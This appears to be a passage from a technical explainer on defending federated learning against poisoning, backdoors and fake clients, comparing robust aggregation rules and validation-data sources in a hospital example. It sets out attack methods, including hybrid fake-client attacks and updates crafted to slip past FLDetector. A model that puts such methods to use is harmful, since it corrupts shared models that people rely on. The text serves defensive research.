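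A pretrained model is least useful for the tasks where a federation most needs its clients' data. CLIP's developers reported weak results on some specialised tasks, including finding tumours in images of lymph nodes. In the hospital federation, the generative model might produce realistic X-rays without the correct signs of tuberculosis, and CLIP might not detect the error. Each repair could then undo part of what the global model had learned from the chest clinic. A medical vision-language model might help, but only if its training data included similar patients. The operator would also have to trust that nobody had planted a backdoor in the pretrained model.

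### Generators trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit how much a generator reveals about any record or client. Once the hospitals have trained a private generator, the server can use the generated films in any number of rounds without consuming more of the privacy budget, because further calculations on the generator's output can't weaken the guarantee. This is an important advantage over adding noise to validators' reports, since the 500 separate accuracy reports in the earlier example required too much noise to be useful. The guarantee covers only the generator, so the hospitals' ordinary updates still need their own protection.

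*Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein et al., 2019) trained text and image generators this way in simulated federations, to help developers find faults in data they couldn't inspect. In one test, a fault inverted light and dark in some users' handwriting, and the generated characters were rough but clear enough to reveal it. Testing updates is harder because the server has to detect small differences between models, which rough images might not show.

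Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro note that stronger privacy usually makes the output less useful. The loss depends heavily on the number of clients. In a common method, each client limits its update to length $S$, and the server adds noise to the sum with a standard deviation of $zS$ per parameter, where $z$ sets the strength of the protection. After dividing by the number of clients $m$, the noise across all $d$ parameters has a typical length of

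$$\frac{zS\sqrt d}{m} .$$

For a generator with a million parameters, $z=1$ and $S=1$, this length is 0.1 with 10,000 phones and 100 with ten hospitals. The average update can't be longer than 1, so the hospitals' noise would be at least 100 times as long as the average update. Some of the noise cancels over many rounds, but a useful generator seems unlikely with so few clients.

Hospitals could instead protect individual films by adding noise during their own training. A hospital with 20,000 films could then learn common patterns much more accurately, but would still have difficulty with rare ones. Suppose a generator trained without a particular film produces a recognisable image of a rare disease in 1% of training runs. With a privacy budget of $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, adding the film can raise this to at most 2.7%. With three such films, the limit is about 20%. The server therefore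 can't get a reliable test for a disease that appears in only one of the chest clinic's films, because the noise that stops the generator from memorising that film also stops it from reliably learning the disease.

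## Whether the benefit of validation data justifies its cost

A federation gives up some privacy, accuracy or computing time whichever source of validation data it uses. It could avoid these losses by choosing a defence that needs no trusted examples. Whether such a defence is good enough depends largely on how many clients an attacker can control, and researchers disagree about what number is realistic.

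### Defences that use only the updates

The trimmed mean works like the coordinate-wise median but keeps more of the values. For each parameter, the server drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values, where $m$ is the number of attackers it expects, and averages the rest. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for testing such rules and gives an example in which three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for a parameter and an attacker sends −4. Dropping −4 and 7 leaves an average of 2.5, compared with an honest average of 4. The attacker still lowers the result because trimming also removes the honest value 7.

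A norm limit shortens any update that exceeds a set length, so one huge update can't dominate the average. Other defences group or weight updates by similarity. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two that make opposite assumptions. FLAME keeps the largest group of updates that point in similar directions, limits their length and adds noise. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, because one attacker running many fake clients tends to send near copies.

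| Defence | What it assumes | How it can fail in the hospital federation |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Most values are honest and close together | It ignores what only the chest clinic has learned |
| Krum | Honest updates lie close together, and $2f+2<n$ | It doesn't select the clinic's update |
| Norm limit | Harmful updates are long | A short backdoor update gets through every round |
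| FLAME | The largest group is honest | The clinic falls outside the group |
| FoolsGold | Attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do | It penalises general hospitals with similar patients |

A server can first make the updates more alike, as bucketing does, for example by replacing each one with the average of its nearest neighbours. González and colleagues recommend such steps when clients' data differ a lot, but averaging also dilutes the chest clinic's update with those of general hospitals.

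The earlier four-update example shows what a trusted reference can add. Trimming one value from each end of $(3,4)$, $(1,0)$, $(-10,0)$ and $(8,-6)$ gives $(2,0)$, so the server makes good progress on $w_1$ without any data. This works only because the two attackers push $w_1$ in opposite directions. If both send $(8,-6)$, trimming gives $(5.5,-3)$. FLTrust, with its original reference of $(1,0)$, gives about $(0.83,-0.15)$, a much smaller move in the wrong direction.

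### The case for simple limits

*Back to the Drawing Board* argues that large phone federations don't need elaborate defences, because an attacker can control very few phones. It puts the realistic maximum at 0.01% of clients for an attacker who manipulates updates and 0.1% for one who can only corrupt training data. These figures come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

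The argument is mainly that manipulating updates is expensive. An attacker has to buy phones at about \$25 each and break their security, or rent or build a network of hacked devices. They then have to avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Those engineers could instead earn money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no check on updates would help.

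If the server selects 50 phones per round and 0.01% are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging at the two maximum shares. Purchase is the shopping-records dataset mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
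| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Plain averaging lost nine or ten percentage points on two of the three datasets, which is substantial, although *Back to the Drawing Board* calls it highly robust at these levels. The evidence for simple limits is stronger. With robust rules, including norm limits, attacks from 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Capping the number of examples each client can train on also worked well against corrupted data, because adding more mislabelled examples makes an attacker's update more damaging.

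Khan and colleagues found further support in a much larger federation, built from about 340,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. An attack from 20% of the users did serious damage, but an attacker would have to control more than 60,000 clients to carry it out. When fewer than 2% were malicious, the attack had no effect, even on plain averaging.

Both studies tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so they don't cover the backdoors on rare inputs that got past a norm limit in Lycklama and colleagues' tests. Those backdoors relied on the attacker taking part in every round, so they threaten hospital federations more than very large phone federations.

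### Fake clients in smaller federations

The cost argument weakens as the federation gets smaller. At \$25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones costs \$2.5 million before wages. In a federation of 10,000 phones, \$25,000 buys another 1,000 phones, which would make up 9% of the enlarged federation.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) studies federations that don't screen new members well. It is compatible with the earlier paper, which Houmansadr also co-wrote, because that paper assumes that operators keep fake accounts out. An attacker can emulate many phones on one computer, but the fake phones have no real data from which to design a convincing update. In a hybrid attack, the attacker therefore takes over a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data and uses the generated examples to design updates for the fake clients.

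The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, divided among 1,000 clients. The table shows accuracy when the server used the coordinate-wise median and 20% of clients were malicious. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Real clients taken over | Fake clients added | Estimated cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | \$251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | \$250 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 244 | \$500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | \$20,000 | 10.6% |

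With data from a single real client, the fake clients did nearly as much damage as 200 compromised real ones, at about one eightieth of the cost. The model was also vulnerable under a norm limit, where a hybrid attack costing \$111 held accuracy to 49.5% with 10% of clients malicious. These costs are only illustrative, because they assume that a hacked device sells for \$1 and that one in 100 runs the target app. Reaching 10% of a federation of a billion phones would take 111 million fake clients, which the operator would probably notice.

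Fake clients are a particular problem for client-held validation data because they can become validators. A root dataset on the server doesn't have this weakness. But Mozaffari and colleagues point out that an attacker with public data resembling the clients' data doesn't need to take over any real clients. A public archive good enough for checking updates could therefore also help an attacker design malicious ones.

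### How likely an attack has to be

Suppose a check lowers accuracy by $c$ percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by $b$ points when there is one. If an attack has probability $p$, the check raises expected accuracy when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Mai and colleagues measured how well a geometric median performed by itself, and then with a loss filter and extra training that both used mismatched server data.

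| Clients' data | Malicious share during an attack | $c$ | $b$ | Attack probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 30% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 45% |
| EMNIST | 60% | 1.5 | 72.5 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 3.6 | 32.8 | 10% |

The mismatched data improved expected accuracy against a malicious minority only if attackers targeted about half of all training runs, but against a malicious majority it did so even when the risk of attack was small. The calculation leaves out privacy and treats every percentage point of accuracy as equally important, so it would undervalue a check that stops a backdoor without changing overall accuracy.

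### FLTrust in a benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used even and uneven splits of the data, and either one or several local training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. FLTrust was the only defence with trusted server data. The table averages the results over all these conditions. DnC removes the updates that lie farthest along the direction in which updates differ most.

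| Defence | MNIST accuracy, manipulated updates | CIFAR-10 accuracy, manipulated updates | MNIST attack success, poisoned data | CIFAR-10 attack success, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
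| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLTrust did best against manipulated updates, especially with unevenly divided data, where it averaged about 80% accuracy across both datasets and the next-best defences averaged about 66%. When the researchers raised the number of attackers on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50 clients, FLTrust lost about 1% of its accuracy and Krum lost about 35%. Krum's guarantee did not cover 24 attackers, because it requires $2f+2$ to be less than the number of clients, where $f$ is the number of attackers.

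Trusted data helped much less against backdoors and flipped labels on CIFAR-10. These attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time against FLTrust and 8.6% against Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. But Multi-Krum sometimes lost more ordinary accuracy. With uneven CIFAR-10 data and one local step per round, its accuracy under these attacks was 52.0%, compared with 65.9% for FLTrust.

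Even FLTrust's lead against manipulated updates may be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues gave the server data from the same distribution as the clients' data, so they didn't test what happens when the two distributions differ. One of their strongest attacks was designed to get past Krum, but they describe none designed to get past FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, FLTrust was only 2.2 points ahead of DnC, which needs no validation data.

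### Common faults in tests of defences

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six common faults.

| Fault | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Reliance on MNIST, an easy dataset | About 30% of papers |
| Identically distributed client data | About 50% |
| A slow training method, which gives attackers more time | About 40% |
| No test in a large federation of devices | Only 24% included one |
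| Simple attacks | About 40% |
| No results for individual clients | Only 4% reported them |

The abstract says the first group used only MNIST, but the paper lists only six such papers, or 12%. The concern about MNIST is still justified, because with 20% of clients malicious and several local steps per round, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

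How researchers divide the data among clients also matters. One common method puts clients in groups and gives every client in a group the same mix of classes. Another draws a separate mix for each client. At each method's most uneven setting on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy under attack with the first method and 59% with the second. Cao and colleagues used the first method for FLTrust's main image tests, so those results may also overstate how well FLTrust works when clients' data differ greatly.

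Weak attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far. Khan and colleagues designed an attack whose updates stay close to the prediction. Under this attack on FEMNIST, FLDetector missed every malicious client, whether they made up 5% or 20% of the total.

Another test measured how much overall accuracy can overstate performance on rare classes. The researchers removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten class accuracies was 27%.

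Khan and colleagues retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack. They chose defences that don't use server data because a real server may have no suitable dataset. Their experiments therefore don't measure what trusted data adds.

### A fair comparison of client-held and public data

An experiment to isolate the effect of the data source would run the same defence twice, once with clients' examples and once with public ones. The hospital federation could do this with 50 films from each hospital and 500 from an archive.

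| What to hold fixed | In the hospital experiment |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Rank every update by its effect on the worst class |
| Number of examples | 500 films in total from each source |
| Attack | Same goal, number of malicious hospitals and effort spent adapting |
| Client mix | Same ten hospitals with the same training films |
| Privacy budget | Same total limit on what each hospital reveals |

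The two sets should be the same size but keep their natural mix of diagnoses, because a shortage of tuberculosis films is part of the archive's mismatch. A second version could equalise the diagnoses to measure the effect of different machines and labelling rules separately.

The malicious updates should vary across runs. An attacker can try out its updates on a public archive beforehand but not on other hospitals' films, though it can mislabel its own films. Reusing the same attack would hide this difference.

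Equal privacy budgets may put client-held data at a disadvantage. A hospital can use its whole budget to protect its updates if the films are public, but if it uses its own films, it also has to protect the scores. If each hospital used half of the earlier budget of 1 for 500 rounds of scores, the noise would be about twice what it was before. Scores from 50 films would be useless, and even scores from 5,000 films would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. The comparison should therefore also include larger validation sets, again with equal totals from both sources.

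A further run in which the server holds 500 films drawn from the honest hospitals' pooled data would separate the effect of mismatch from the effect of who holds the films. Another run, in which the server uses a norm limit and a trimmed mean but no validation data, would show whether the validation check is worth having.

The results should include each defence's score under the worst attack as well as its average. A defence that scores 80%, 80% and 20% under three attacks has a higher average (60%) than one that scores 58% under all three, but an attacker would choose the third attack. González and colleagues report the lowest score across attacks for this reason. But they take each score from the best round of training, which an operator may be unable to identify, so scores from the final round would be better.

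The test set also needs enough rare cases. If 4% of 1,000 test films show tuberculosis, only 40 do. If a model recognises 80% of those, the standard error of that rate is about 6 percentage points, which could hide a real difference between the data sources. With 1,000 tuberculosis films, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

Neither 2025 study makes this comparison, and the closest experiments omit important parts of it. Andreina and colleagues applied BaFFLe's test to both server-held and client-held data, but they compared one server with ten voting clients, and both kinds of data came from the same dataset. Cao and colleagues changed only the root dataset, but took all of it from the clients' pool. The tests of FLShield and SLVR compared different scoring rules as well as different data.

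### Phones and hospitals

A norm limit is a reasonable starting point for a very large phone federation that screens its members. It doesn't require the server to have any examples or a record of each phone's earlier behaviour. Not needing a record matters because a phone may take part in only a few rounds, which Khan and colleagues give as a reason FLDetector doesn't suit such federations.

Phones sometimes generate validation labels through normal use. A keyboard can test its prediction against the next word the user types, for example, but photographs usually need someone to label them. Testing also uses the phone's battery and data allowance. BaFFLe's 200 MB download is a heavy demand on one phone, even if the server asks each phone only occasionally. A smaller app with open registration has more reason to accept these demands, but it should screen out fake clients first, because otherwise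 they may vote on the updates.

A hospital can handle the download and computing more easily, and the other participants can investigate it if its updates look wrong. Obtaining labels for rare diseases is harder. If 4% of chest X-rays show tuberculosis, radiologists have to review about 1,250 randomly chosen X-rays to find 50 cases. The chest clinic could supply the cases much faster, but the other participants would then depend on its labels to judge everyone's updates, including the clinic's own.
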